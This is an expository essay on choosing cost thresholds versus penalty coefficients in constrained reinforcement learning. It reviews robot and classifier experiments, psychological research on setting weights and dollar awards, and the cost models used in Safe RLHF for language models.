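Even when some penalty coefficient matches a threshold, the designer has to find it, and each guess usually means training again from scratch. Since 2017, several research teams have compared this search with constrained training. They generally found that the search took several runs or failed, while a constrained method came close to the threshold in one run. But constrained methods have extra settings to tune, and all of these teams judged success mainly by whether the trained system met a threshold.

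### Comparisons from 2017 to 2022

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues tried only three penalty coefficients, 1, 5 and 50, when training a four-legged robot to run in a circle. At 1, the robot incurred enormous costs, and at 5 it never learned to earn reward. Their constrained algorithm, which set the penalties automatically, kept the cost close to the limit.

A workable coefficient may lie between 1 and 5, but the paper reports no attempts in that range. Its result shows that a fivefold increase can take a coefficient from too small to too large. Three values are too few to show how long a proper search would take.

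Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues made a fuller comparison in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019). They wanted a simulated four-legged robot to walk over rough ground at a target speed while using as little power as possible. In their constrained version, the threshold was a minimum speed and training minimised power. In the fixed-coefficient version, the robot was rewarded for speed up to the target, minus a coefficient times its power use, so this reward also contained the target.

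The table shows how far the robot's average speed was above or below the target, in metres per second. The average power penalty, in watts, is in brackets. Each figure is an average over four trained robots.

| Target speed | Coefficient 0.003 | Coefficient 0.001 | Coefficient 0.0003 | Coefficient 0.0001 | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.10 (36) | −0.01 (104) | +0.07 (112) | +0.10 (245) | +0.01 (127) |
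| 0.2 | −0.20 (46) | −0.01 (210) | +0.15 (207) | +0.23 (400) | +0.03 (107) |
| 0.3 | −0.30 (50) | +0.06 (155) | +0.16 (213) | +0.24 (430) | +0.04 (90) |
| 0.4 | −0.40 (54) | +0.06 (196) | +0.11 (306) | +0.32 (628) | +0.05 (133) |
| 0.5 | −0.50 (61) | +0.13 (251) | +0.13 (333) | +0.26 (808) | +0.05 (143) |

With a penalty coefficient of 0.003, the robot stood still whatever the target. With a coefficient of 0.001, it came within 0.01 of the two lowest targets, but at the 0.2 target it used about twice as much power as the constrained robot. The constrained robots were within 0.05 of every target.

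Bohez and colleagues also tried the four coefficients without the target in the reward, which is closer to the situation of a designer who sets only a coefficient. None of the four produced a moderate speed. At 0.003 the robot again stood still, and at the other three values it moved at about 1.25 metres per second and reached the end of the course before time ran out.

They then trained single policies to walk at any speed up to 0.5. The best coefficient depended on the speed. A coefficient of 0.001 was almost exact at a target of 0.1 but fell 0.1 short at 0.5, where 0.0003 was almost exact. The constrained policy stayed within 0.05 of the target over the whole range. At 0.6, faster than anything in its training, it fell 0.04 short of the minimum.

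*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports the largest search. Roy and colleagues took their task in which a character has to reach a goal, with requirements for the marker and the forbidden terrain (lava), and added a third requirement, to avoid running out of energy. They tried seven coefficients for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, in every combination.

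| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many (all seven met the requirement) |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

With one easy requirement, almost any coefficient would work. With two requirements, an engineer who tried the 49 combinations in random order would need about 17 runs on average to find a good one. With five, the full grid would take 16,807 runs. Nobody would search that way, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search strategy would help.

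Their constrained method handled five requirements successfully when they imposed them one at a time. When they imposed all five together, the agent met them but failed completely to reach the goal. They then added a sixth constraint, that the agent reach the goal in 99 per cent of episodes, and the agent met all six.

This is impressive next to 343 failures, but Roy and colleagues didn't run the constrained method on the grid's sets of two or three requirements. They also trained the agents with five requirements for 10 million steps and the grid agents for only 3 million. The constrained agent first failed by settling into behaviour that broke no rules and achieved nothing, even though training was choosing the penalties. The grid agents may have got stuck in the same way, in which case longer training or a larger reward for reaching the goal might have helped more than better coefficients.

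### Two smaller tests with clearer counts

Ramirez and colleagues ran their comparisons on classifiers, which learn from labelled examples and take seconds or minutes to train. In one experiment, a network that recognises handwritten digits was allowed to use at most 50 per cent of its connections. The penalty was a coefficient times the network's density, which is the percentage of connections in use. They started with one coefficient that was too small and one that was too large, then repeatedly tried the midpoint on a logarithmic scale until the density was within one percentage point of 50.

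| Run | Coefficient | Density (%) | Training accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5 | 99.97 |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3 | 99.97 |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1 | 99.96 |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2 | 100.00 |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0 | 100.00 |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9 | 99.99 |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5 | 99.99 |

Each run took about eight minutes, so the search took nearly an hour. Ramirez and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it their own, to show that a constrained method can solve the same problem in one run. They found that a constrained run took 1.6 per cent longer than a penalised one.

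The count of seven depends on the stopping rule. The requirement was a density of "at most 50 per cent", and run 2 met it with 25.3 per cent. A designer who only had to meet the requirement could have stopped there, because the other five runs were needed only to bring the density almost exactly to 50 per cent. Ramirez and colleagues object that overshooting sacrifices performance by making the network smaller than necessary, but run 2's training accuracy was only 0.02 points below run 7's.

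Overshooting is harmful in the other experiment by Ramirez and colleagues. A simple classifier must sort 400 points, half of them in class 0, while giving class 0 an average probability of at least 70 per cent. Meeting this requirement means misclassifying some points. They tried each of 20 values (zero and 19 from 0.0001 to 100) as a penalty coefficient and as the step size of a Lagrangian method.

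No coefficient brought the average probability within one point of 70 per cent. The 14 smallest left it between 50 and 54 per cent, the next, 2.15, raised it to 75 per cent, and the five largest raised it to between 89 and 99.5 per cent. The six largest coefficients therefore met the requirement, but accuracy was only 74 per cent at 2.15 and about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, above that. With the Lagrangian method, 15 of the 20 step sizes reached the target, with an accuracy of 84 per cent. The other five were too small for the multiplier to reach its final value before training ended.

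Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a finer sweep might well find a suitable coefficient between 1 and 2.15. The multiplier finished at about 1.83 in the successful runs, which suggests where in that range to look. A few more rounds of halving the gap would probably have found a suitable value. The sweep shows that widely spaced guesses can miss such a value, which is a weaker result than showing that a finer search fails.

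The sweep is good evidence that the step size, the Lagrangian method's extra setting, doesn't always need careful tuning. But the designer states the requirement with the threshold, so the sweep can't show that a threshold of 70 per cent was easier to choose than a penalty coefficient of 1.83.

### What constrained methods need and where they miss

A threshold takes one run to get right only if the trained agent meets it. On Ray and colleagues' 18 Safety Gym tasks, the Lagrangian methods came close to the cost limit of 25 on average, but they earned only 24 and 33 per cent as much reward as a standard algorithm without constraints. The 2017 algorithm by Achiam and colleagues earned 78 per cent but far exceeded the limit. Ray and colleagues trained no agents with a fixed penalty, so we can't tell from their benchmark whether a good coefficient would have earned more reward at the same cost.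 Meeting the limit on the crowded levels may require giving up a lot of reward.

*CSPO* reports more recent results for 12 constrained methods on nine tasks, with five training runs per task and a cost limit of 25. The standard Lagrangian method finished above the limit on four tasks. Three of these misses were small enough to be chance, but on the fourth, a swimming task, the average cost was 30.5. A version with damped multiplier updates also finished above the limit on four tasks. On one navigation task where its cost was close to the limit, its reward was 6.4, compared with 21.8 for the standard version.

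Such misses happen partly because the multiplier lags behind the agent, which causes the swings described in the first section. Achiam and colleagues saw this in 2017, when they trained the circling robot with a Lagrangian method. The robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, around the 350th round of training, and then its cost jumped before the multiplier could catch up. When the multiplier started at 1,000, a simpler robot stayed within the limit but could lose much of its reward.

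The remedies usually add settings:

- Bohez and colleagues found that a single multiplier made their walking robot swing between too slow and too fast. They replaced it with a neural network that calculates a multiplier for each situation.
- Roy and colleagues rescaled their multipliers so that none could grow without limit. In a test, they asked an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and switched to an achievable requirement after 7.5 million steps. Without the rescaling, the multiplier kept growing and the agent's performance collapsed.
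- *CSPO* strengthens the penalty whenever the agent is over the limit, and its average cost was below 25 on all nine tasks. The strength is a new setting, which was 0.85 for the movement tasks and 0.3 for navigation. The paper also proposes a rule for adjusting it automatically.

Some of these settings vary greatly between tasks. Roy and colleagues used a learning rate for the multipliers of 0.03 in a small arena and 0.00005 in a large game world, a 600-fold difference. In their preliminary experiments, updating the multipliers very frequently led to overshooting. Runs like these are part of the work of using a threshold, but only the sweep by Ramirez and colleagues gives any idea of how many a designer might need. Ramirez and colleagues also say that constrained methods often fall short of working "out of the box".

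The four teams that tested fixed coefficients also had a stake in the result. Three were introducing constrained methods and the fourth was arguing for constraints, so they had more reason to perfect the constrained method than to search cleverly for a coefficient. *CSPO* doesn't provide a more neutral test of fixed coefficients, because none of its 12 methods applies a fixed penalty to every unit of cost. A more neutral comparison would give both sides the same number of runs and let someone who favours penalties search for the coefficients.

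### Success means meeting a threshold

A neutral team would still have to decide what counts as success. In the comparisons above, the experimenters chose a threshold, gave it to the constrained method, and then checked whether fixed coefficients could reach it. Thresholds will nearly always do better in this test, because the designer already has the right threshold and only has to enter it.

The comparison is still useful because many designers start with a limit. If a city allows five collisions per 1,000 hours, a delivery firm needs to know how to train a robot that stays within that limit. The experiments are directly relevant to that firm, but much less so to one that starts with a price per collision.

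Suppose the firm has worked out that each collision does $800 of harm. At λ = 0.8, policy D scores 72 and policies C and E score 68, so D is the right choice. A researcher who had set the threshold at five collisions would record D as a failure, because it has ten. Ray and colleagues' ranking rule would place D below every policy that meets the limit, including policy A, which earns half as much.

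Another experiment by Bohez and colleagues shows how much the verdict on the two methods can depend on the rule used to judge them. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk with as little force as possible while earning a minimum reward of 0.9 out of 1. In the second half of each episode, it averaged 0.90. A humanoid trained on the benchmark's original reward, which included a fixed bonus for using less force, averaged 0.99 but scored 36 per cent worse on force. Which humanoid is better depends on whether walking better than 0.9 is worth the extra force.

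### Running the test in reverse

In the reverse test, the experimenters would fix the value of avoiding one unit of harm, then count how many thresholds a designer has to try before the implied penalty coefficient matches it. A designer using a coefficient would enter that value and train once.

Suppose the price is $2,000 per collision for the delivery robot and the step size is 0.1. A first threshold of d = 10 leads to policy D and a final multiplier of 1, which is half the price, so the threshold is too loose. Lowering it to d = 2 leads to policy B and a multiplier of 4.2, so it is now too strict. At d = 5, training leads to policy C and a multiplier of 2, which matches the price. Finding the threshold takes three runs, while the coefficient takes only one. The reverse was true in the first section, where an operator who wanted at most five collisions had to try three coefficients but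 only one threshold.

Ramirez and colleagues' digit experiment allows a rough estimate of how many runs it takes to find a suitable limit. Suppose the penalty coefficient for density that matches a designer's preferences is 0.221, the value from run 7. Assume also that training under a density limit ends with a multiplier equal to the coefficient that gives the same density. The designer starts with limits of 85 and 25 per cent, tries the midpoint each time, and stops when the multiplier is within 10 per cent of 0.221. Interpolating between the rows of the table, limits of 55, 40, 47.5 and 51 per cent would give multipliers of about 0.16, 0.40, 0.26 and 0.21. The search therefore takes six runs, almost as many as the original search for a coefficient.

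None of the teams discussed here ran the reverse test. Anyone who did would need a careful rule for what counts as a match. With a step size of 0.2, the delivery robot's multiplier stops at 3 when d = 5, and the operator might wrongly conclude that the cap was too strict. Scoring each trained policy at the stated price would be safer. At $2,000 per collision, a cap of 10 leaves the firm $2,000 worse off than C, and a cap of 2 leaves it $6,000 worse off.

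Each test favours the number it starts from. In a fairer test, designers would get a description of the task but neither number, and we would count the runs they needed to get a result that satisfied them. Thresholds might do well in such a test, because they let a designer choose which outcomes to look at. In Ramirez and colleagues' sweep, 19 of the 20 coefficients gave an average probability either below 55 per cent or above 88 per cent, so a designer would have learned little about the range in between. Setting thresholds of 60, 70 and 80 per cent should give three usefully different classifiers, if training meets each target.

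The experiments make a good case for entering a limit as a threshold when the designer already has one. In the digit experiment, this would save about six runs if the density had to be close to 50 per cent, and it would probably save more with several requirements at once. But the extra runs would not have helped the designer decide whether 50 per cent was the right limit. Training accuracy was almost the same at 25, 50 and 85 per cent, so a designer who only wanted a small, accurate network would have had no reason to choose 50.

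## What studies of human judgement say about setting limits and weights

The training experiments show how agents respond to numbers that researchers chose. To learn whether people find a cost threshold or a penalty coefficient easier to choose, a study would have to ask them to specify the same agent's behaviour with each and compare the results. None of the studies discussed here did that. The closest ones asked experts to write reward functions, people to weight the features of a choice, or potential jurors to put a dollar figure on wrongdoing.

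### Experts writing reward functions

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its goal is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose an algorithm and four rewards, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

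Participants could have stated the goal exactly with a simple reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97 per cent wrote something more complicated, and 16 of the 30 participants submitted rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts of the grid.

Booth and colleagues traced many of these failures to the way 83 per cent of participants chose rewards, which was to rank the four conditions from best to worst and give each a number to match. One participant chose 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink for the whole episode. The agent collects 0.3 at every step there, whereas going to the food risks becoming thirsty and receiving −1 a step on the way back. Only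 30 per cent of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time.

An operator could make the same mistake with a penalty coefficient by asking only how bad a collision is compared with a good hour's work. The robot compares totals, so the operator should ask how many good hours make up for a collision. The break-even check by Knox and colleagues would catch the error, but few of these experts seem to have done such arithmetic unprompted.

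The study gives some support to OpenAI's argument for specifying outcomes, because participants knew the outcome they wanted and many chose rewards that didn't produce it. But they had to set four interacting rewards, which is harder than setting one coefficient. Nothing in the grid was harmful, so they didn't have to decide how much harm to accept, and they never set a threshold. A threshold limits total cost, so people who forget that rewards accumulate may make the same mistake with costs.

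In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether feedback helps. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. Participants studied 15 pairs of video clips to learn which landings an expert preferred, then adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. The software showed the total reward each clip would earn under the current weights, but participants trained no agents while they worked. Six participants also saw a score from −1 to 1 for how well the weights agreed with the expert's preferences.

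Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on the final weights. The agents landed on the pad in 63 per cent of tests when the weights came from the group with the score, and in 20 per cent when they came from the five participants without it. The standard error for the unaided group was 20 percentage points. If it was calculated across participants, it would fit one person whose weights nearly always worked and four whose weights almost never did. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but one more unaided participant with successful weights would have doubled that group's average.

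Participants without the score adjusted their weights 50 times on average, and those with it 44 times. This was hard work for people with advanced degrees, even though each adjustment took effect at once. A designer setting a threshold could use the same clips more simply, by adding up the cost in each and checking which ones exceed the limit. But the clips would not show how much reward the agent would lose by staying within the limit.

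Another way to help people is to ask them for choices instead of numbers. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), participants turned a set of traffic rules into a specification for a robot. They then revised it by choosing between two paths up to 20 times. For each path, they saw how long it took and which penalised rules it broke. At the end, several sets of weights could still fit a participant's choices, so the software had to pick one.

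This may not matter for the delivery robot. An operator who prefers policy C to both B and D has narrowed λ only to a range, but every coefficient in that range selects C, so choices like these can determine the robot's behaviour without giving an exact value for λ. They would also be enough to set a threshold, since they show that the operator accepts five collisions at C's earnings.

### Weights and the range of outcomes

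Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several good and bad features, have long studied weights. They often score each feature from zero for the worst available option to ten for the best, then ask how much weight each feature deserves. The right weight depends on how far apart the best and worst options are on that feature. Price may be the most important thing about a car, but it should get little weight when all the cars cost nearly the same.

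Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives an example with three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. A buyer gives price 70 per cent of the weight and splits the rest equally among fuel economy, performance and style. The cheapest car scores 7 out of 10 and the most expensive scores 3 (Monat prints 0.3, but his weights give 3), although the most expensive car costs only $200 more and is better in every other way. If the buyer adjusts the weights to suit the small range of prices, the weight on price falls to 18 per cent and the most expensive car wins easily.

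When an attribute's range changes, people adjust its weight in the right direction but not far enough, as von Nitzsch and Weber found in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993). Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments in which the size of the error depended on the question. Monat gives the results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment.

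| What Fischer asked people to do | Adjustment to the range |
|---|---|
| Rate how important each feature is | 0.12 |
| Rate how much a move from worst to best on each feature matters | 0.62 |
| State how much of one feature they would trade for another | 0.63 to 0.78 |

The average in von Nitzsch and Weber's study was 0.34. Monat also describes experiments by Beattie and Baron in which people ignored the range in five cases out of six. He cites Stewart and Ely's suggestion that people asked for weights report general values or attitudes rather than specific trade-offs.

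Suppose the delivery robot's operator scores the five policies in this way and gives earnings and safety equal weight. The policies' earnings differ by up to $44,000 and their collisions by up to 20, so equal weights make one collision equivalent to $2,200 of earnings, and C scores highest. The city then bans robots that have more than five collisions, which leaves A, B and C. Earnings now differ by up to $32,000 and collisions by up to five, so equal weights make one collision equivalent to $6,400. B now scores highest, although C is still available and the operator's view of collisions hasn't changed. To keep a collision equivalent to $2,200, the operator would have to cut the weight on safety from 50 to about 26 per cent, but people who rate importance directly would hardly change it.

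This evidence counts against a coefficient that multiplies a rescaled or invented score, but not against one written as $2,200 per collision. That price refers to a fixed change, one collision, so it should stay the same when the other policies are removed from the comparison. In Fischer's experiments, the question most like a price, which asked people for trade-offs, also produced the best adjustment. However, it had its own bias, because people who answered it gave the most important feature more weight than people who answered the other questions did.

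Monat proposes scoring each feature between extremes drawn from the person's own experience, regardless of the options available. Importance ratings would then mean the same thing across decisions. The operator would decide once what counts as a terrible number of collisions and a terrible year's earnings. Monat also concedes that poor adjustment often doesn't change the final choice.

A cap on collisions avoids the problem because it has no weights to adjust. The experiments tested only how people handle weights, so they don't show whether people choose caps well.

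### Putting wrongdoing in dollars

If prices are the best way to state a coefficient, it matters whether people can name them consistently. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade tested this in *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997) with 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Punitive damages are payments that a court adds to a victim's compensation to punish the wrongdoer. Each participant read ten short accounts, each about a customer who had been injured by a company's product and had already won $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and another rated how severely the company deserved to be punished, both from 0 to 6. A third group named a sum in dollars for the punitive damages.

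Sunstein and colleagues tested how much a verdict depends on who happens to be on the jury. They drew random groups of 12 answers and treated the middle answer in each group as that jury's verdict. They then measured the correlation between the verdicts of one set of juries and another across 28 versions of the cases, with 1 meaning perfect agreement, and repeated this with groups of 30.

| Question | Juries of 12 | Juries of 30 |
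|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

People largely agreed about which companies had behaved worst but disagreed about how much the companies should pay. In one case the typical verdict was $2 million, but 95 per cent of the simulated verdicts fell between $500,000 and $15 million. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) presents the same finding for a more technical audience.

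Sunstein and colleagues explain it by comparing dollars with the scales psychologists use for loudness. A scale from 0 to 6 has labels at both ends, but a scale with a zero and no upper limit needs a reference point, called a modulus, such as "call this noise 5". Without one, people invent their own. One person may give two sounds 200 and 500 while another gives them 10 and 25. They agree that the second sound is two and a half times as loud as the first, but their numbers differ by a factor of 20.

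A coefficient in dollars per collision uses this kind of scale. If operators' prices for a collision varied in the same proportions as the verdicts in that case, around a typical value of $2,000, they would range from $500 to $15,000. The delivery robot would follow D at one end of that range and A at the other.

A threshold is also on a scale with a zero and no upper limit. If operators' thresholds varied in the same proportions around five collisions, they would run from 1.25 to 37.5, which would select anything from A to E. The study therefore doesn't support choosing thresholds over penalty coefficients. It suggests that people will set either number erratically if they have nothing to compare it with. Expressing the threshold as a share of time would give it an upper limit, but not a useful one for rare events.

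People might disagree more or less about λ than participants did about punitive damages. Punitive damages are meant to punish, and participants demanded nearly twice as much from large companies as from medium-sized ones, although they rated the deserved punishment about the same. A coefficient is meant to measure harm, which doesn't depend on the wealth of the robot's owner. Participants also read short summaries, without hearing lawyers' arguments or discussing the cases with one another. Exxon paid for the research, though Sunstein and colleagues say the company bears no responsibility for their conclusions.

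Discussion may not help people set a penalty. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews a book of about twenty experiments in which deliberation made jury awards larger and more variable. A safety committee that chooses a penalty coefficient by discussion could face the same problem, although engineers with accident data are in a different position from jurors without any.

A reference point seems to help. Sunstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Saks and colleagues on awards for pain and suffering, which are closer to a price for harm. Awards varied much less when people first learned the average award for similar injuries, or saw examples. The official value of a statistical life could serve as a reference point for λ, and the accident rate of human couriers could serve as one for d.

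Sunstein and colleagues also found that they could get better dollar figures by asking juries for punishment ratings instead. They used the whole sample to work out how ratings corresponded to typical awards, then converted each jury's rating into a sum. In the median case, the amounts juries named directly were more than twice as far from the typical award as the sums converted from ratings. A designer could use ratings in a similar way to weight different accidents relative to one another. Ray and colleagues, for example, could have run a quick survey to find out whether people think touching a vase is as serious as entering a hazard zone. A designer could not tell from the ratings alone how much in earnings to give up, because converting them into dollars still requires dollar answers from a large group.

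People could answer consistently and still give poor prices. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade argue in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?* (1999) that dollar answers to questions about public issues are better understood as attitudes than as economic preferences. One sign is that the answers barely change with the size of the problem. Suppose an operator would pay $9,000 to avoid one collision and also $9,000 to avoid five. The first answer gives a coefficient of $9,000 per collision and selects B, while the second gives $1,800 and selects C. Neighbours asked what they would pay for a quieter street could give answers with the same problem. An operator can guard against it by asking about several amounts of harm and checking that the prices per unit of harm agree.

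### Where anchors come from

People who are unsure of a number tend to choose one close to a number they have recently seen, which psychologists call anchoring. According to Sunstein and colleagues, experiments show that the amount a plaintiff demands influences the award, and that people are more easily influenced when they have little confidence in their own judgement. Both trial records and experiments show that punitive awards also tend to rise with the compensation already granted.

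This evidence comes from sums of money, so it applies most directly to coefficients. But thresholds are probably affected too, since designers have shown little sign of confidence in them. A cap of 10 collisions might seem strict to an operator who knows that the unconstrained robot has 20, but reckless to one who knows that a human courier has 2. Zhang and colleagues used the unconstrained robot as an anchor in their method, setting each speed limit at half the speed it reached.

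*CSPO* uses the same cost limit of 25 that Ray and colleagues chose in 2019. Researchers have good reason to reuse a limit if they want to compare results, so this isn't necessarily anchoring. But a newcomer who sees 25 in paper after paper could easily take it for a considered judgement about safety.

Sunstein and colleagues point out that anchors can make awards more predictable if everybody uses the same one, but the awards are then arbitrary in a different way. The same is true of a shared limit. If every delivery firm copied a cap of five from the first firm to publish one, their caps would agree, but that agreement would not be evidence that five was right.

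Seeing several cases together may be a better remedy. Participants who judged a case on its own tended to place it near the middle of the scale, and comparing it with other cases made them separate serious conduct from mild. An operator setting limits for collisions, blocked pavements and scratched parcels might do better to set them all at one sitting.

### Software that asks for targets or trade-offs

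Researchers in multi-objective optimisation, the study of how to find good compromises between conflicting goals, have built software that asks users for limits and weights in many different ways. The program shows a possible solution, the user responds, and the program calculates another. *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz, 2021) lists the kinds of response these programs ask for, including a desired level for each goal, a bound that one goal must stay within while the others improve, a set of weights, and a rate at which the user would trade one goal for another. Bounds correspond closely to cost thresholds, and trade-off rates to penalty coefficients.

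Afsar and colleagues found 48 experiments in 45 papers. About half tested a single method, usually one the paper itself proposed. Most of the experiments involved no real users. Researchers often replaced the user with a formula that scores each solution, then measured how close the method came to the best score. Such a test can show that a method works if its user answers correctly, but not which question people find easier, because a formula produces none of the errors people make when judging trade-offs.

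A few experiments did use people. In *Comparative Evaluation of Some Interactive Approaches to Multicriterion Optimization* (1975), Jyrki Wallenius had business students and managers plan production, stock and staffing for a fictitious company, using two published methods and simple trial and error. In Geoffrion's method, users state trade-off rates. In the STEP-method, they state how far a goal that is already satisfactory may get worse, which is a kind of limit. This design is close to the comparison needed to resolve the dispute over d and λ, and it included people who make such decisions for a living.

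Such comparisons are hard to run fairly. Afsar and colleagues note that users learn about the problem as they go, so the order in which they try the methods affects the results. Students may not care about the outcome unless they are responsible for it, and experts who do care are too few for a large experiment. Afsar and colleagues also argue that no single measure can capture how well a method performs, because this depends on the problem and the person. A count of how often targets or weights did better would therefore be weak evidence for either.

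The results would carry over only partly to training an agent. A user of this software sees a solution before answering and can correct a poor answer in the next round. A delivery firm's operator usually has to choose a number before seeing a solution, and may wait hours or days to see its effect. The studies are a better guide to a second or third attempt, when the operator knows, for example, that the robot has ten collisions and earns $80,000, and can say whether they would give up some of that money for fewer collisions.

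### Liking a method and using it accurately

People may find a number easy to state and still state the wrong one. Several of these studies measured effort and accuracy separately, and the numbers that took less effort to state were not always more accurate.

In the grid experiment by Booth and colleagues, participants submitted the reward function they thought best. Twenty-two of them had tried several and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 had rejected another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's final choice earned a total of 1,031 with one algorithm, compared with 138,092 for a reward function that person had tried and dropped. Part of the gap may reflect the algorithms, since participants were choosing for their own set-up rather than for the algorithms in the test. Even so, participants' satisfaction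 with a reward function was a poor guide to whether it was the best they had found.

Users of interactive software also stop after surprisingly few rounds, according to Afsar and colleagues. One explanation is that moving from one good compromise to another always makes something worse, and people feel the loss more than the gain. A user can be content with a solution because changing it is unpleasant. An operator who sees the robot meet its first cap might stop for the same reason, without checking how much a tighter cap would reduce performance.

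In the Lunar Lander study, participants who saw the agreement score produced better weights and also reported a 30 per cent lower workload on a standard questionnaire. However, the questionnaire asks people how successful they felt, and only this group had a score to judge by, which may account for some of the difference. When Sunstein and colleagues asked jurors what had been hardest, they emphasised setting the dollar amounts, which was also where they disagreed most.

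Measuring accuracy requires a right answer, which researchers have supplied in different ways. For *CRED* (2026), a study of robots that learn from people's choices, researchers picked a set of weights, wrote task instructions to match, and compared those weights with the ones the program inferred from each participant's choices. In a result separate from accuracy, participants found the study's new method less mentally demanding. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) likewise reports on the quality of people's reward functions, the time they took and how easy they found the process.

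This works when people are carrying out instructions, but not when the question is how much harm they themselves would accept, because nobody else has the right answer. In a study of sites for nuclear waste, von Winterfeldt, Eppel and Borcherding had 200 people use four ways of setting weights, one of which was to put a price on each feature. They checked, among other things, whether each person's answers were consistent and whether different methods gave the same weights. Consistency is a weaker test than accuracy, since a person can be consistently wrong, but inconsistent answers can't all be right.

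Researchers could run a more direct test with the delivery robot's table. They could ask people to set a cap and a price per collision before seeing the table, then show them all five policies and ask which they would choose. Someone who had set a cap of two and a price of $2,000, and then chose C, would have done better with the price, even if the cap had felt natural. Some people would change their minds on seeing the earnings, so a mismatch wouldn't always mean that they had misstated what they wanted. The test would still show how far each number was from the choice they made after seeing the table.

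## Thresholds and weights in language-model training

People know what a collision is even if they have never seen the delivery robot, but language models, the programs behind chatbots, can do harm in ways that are harder to count. A reply might insult someone, give false medical advice or explain how to commit a crime, and no sensor detects all three. Developers therefore often train a second model to score replies for harm, and use its score as the cost. To set a cost threshold, a designer then has to choose a limit on that score.

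### How comparisons become scores

Such scoring models usually come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two replies to the same prompt and say which is better. A reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write replies that score well. The standard formula for predicting the choices, named after Bradley and Terry, is

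P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)),

where R is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A reply that scores one point more than another wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that scores three points more wins 95 per cent.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons can't show where zero should be. Because people compare only replies to the same prompt, the model could even add ten points to every reply to one prompt and subtract ten from every reply to another. A limit on the average score would then depend on offsets that nobody chose.

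The size of a point is also hard to interpret, because a gap in score measures how reliably people agree that one reply is worse, not how much worse it is. Nearly everyone might agree that a mild insult is more harmful than a polite greeting, and that a bomb recipe is more harmful than the insult. If the level of agreement is the same in both cases, the two gaps in score are the same, although the second difference in harm is far larger. Ramirez and colleagues favour thresholds partly because a threshold has the same units as the quantity it limits, but here those units exist only inside the scoring model.

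*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes training a language model to reach a minimum score on each of several reward models fitted to comparisons. The method subtracts each minimum from its score, so every threshold becomes zero. This simplifies the algebra, but someone still has to choose each minimum.

### The zero point in Safe RLHF

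*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) supplied the missing zero by collecting safety labels as well as rankings. Crowdworkers checked each reply against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech and financial crime, and labelled it safe if it posed no risk in any of them and harmful otherwise. They also ranked replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.

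The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful replies. To use the labels, Dai and colleagues imagined a reply exactly on the border between safe and harmful, and gave it a cost of zero. The probability that a reply is harmful is then the probability that people would judge it worse than the border reply:

P(harmful) = σ(C),

where C is the reply's cost. A cost of 0 means an even chance of a harmful label, and a cost of −3 means a chance of about 5 per cent.

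Zero therefore means the same thing for every prompt, while other values have a consistent meaning only if the cost model's probabilities are accurate. Dai and colleagues trained their language model in three rounds, with a new cost model each time. In the second and third rounds they added a term that pulls scores towards zero, so the same reply could score −4 in one round and −3 in the next without being any more harmful.

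Ideally, every reply would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so the paper limits the average cost instead. The threshold was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. The labels give some reason for choosing 0, but the paper doesn't explain the choice of −3.

An average also doesn't show how many replies are harmful. If every reply scores −3, about 5 per cent should be harmful. But if three quarters of the replies score −6 and a quarter score +6, the average is still −3, and about a quarter are harmful. With a learned cost, extremely safe replies can offset dangerous ones, which can't happen when counting collisions because a robot can't have fewer than zero.

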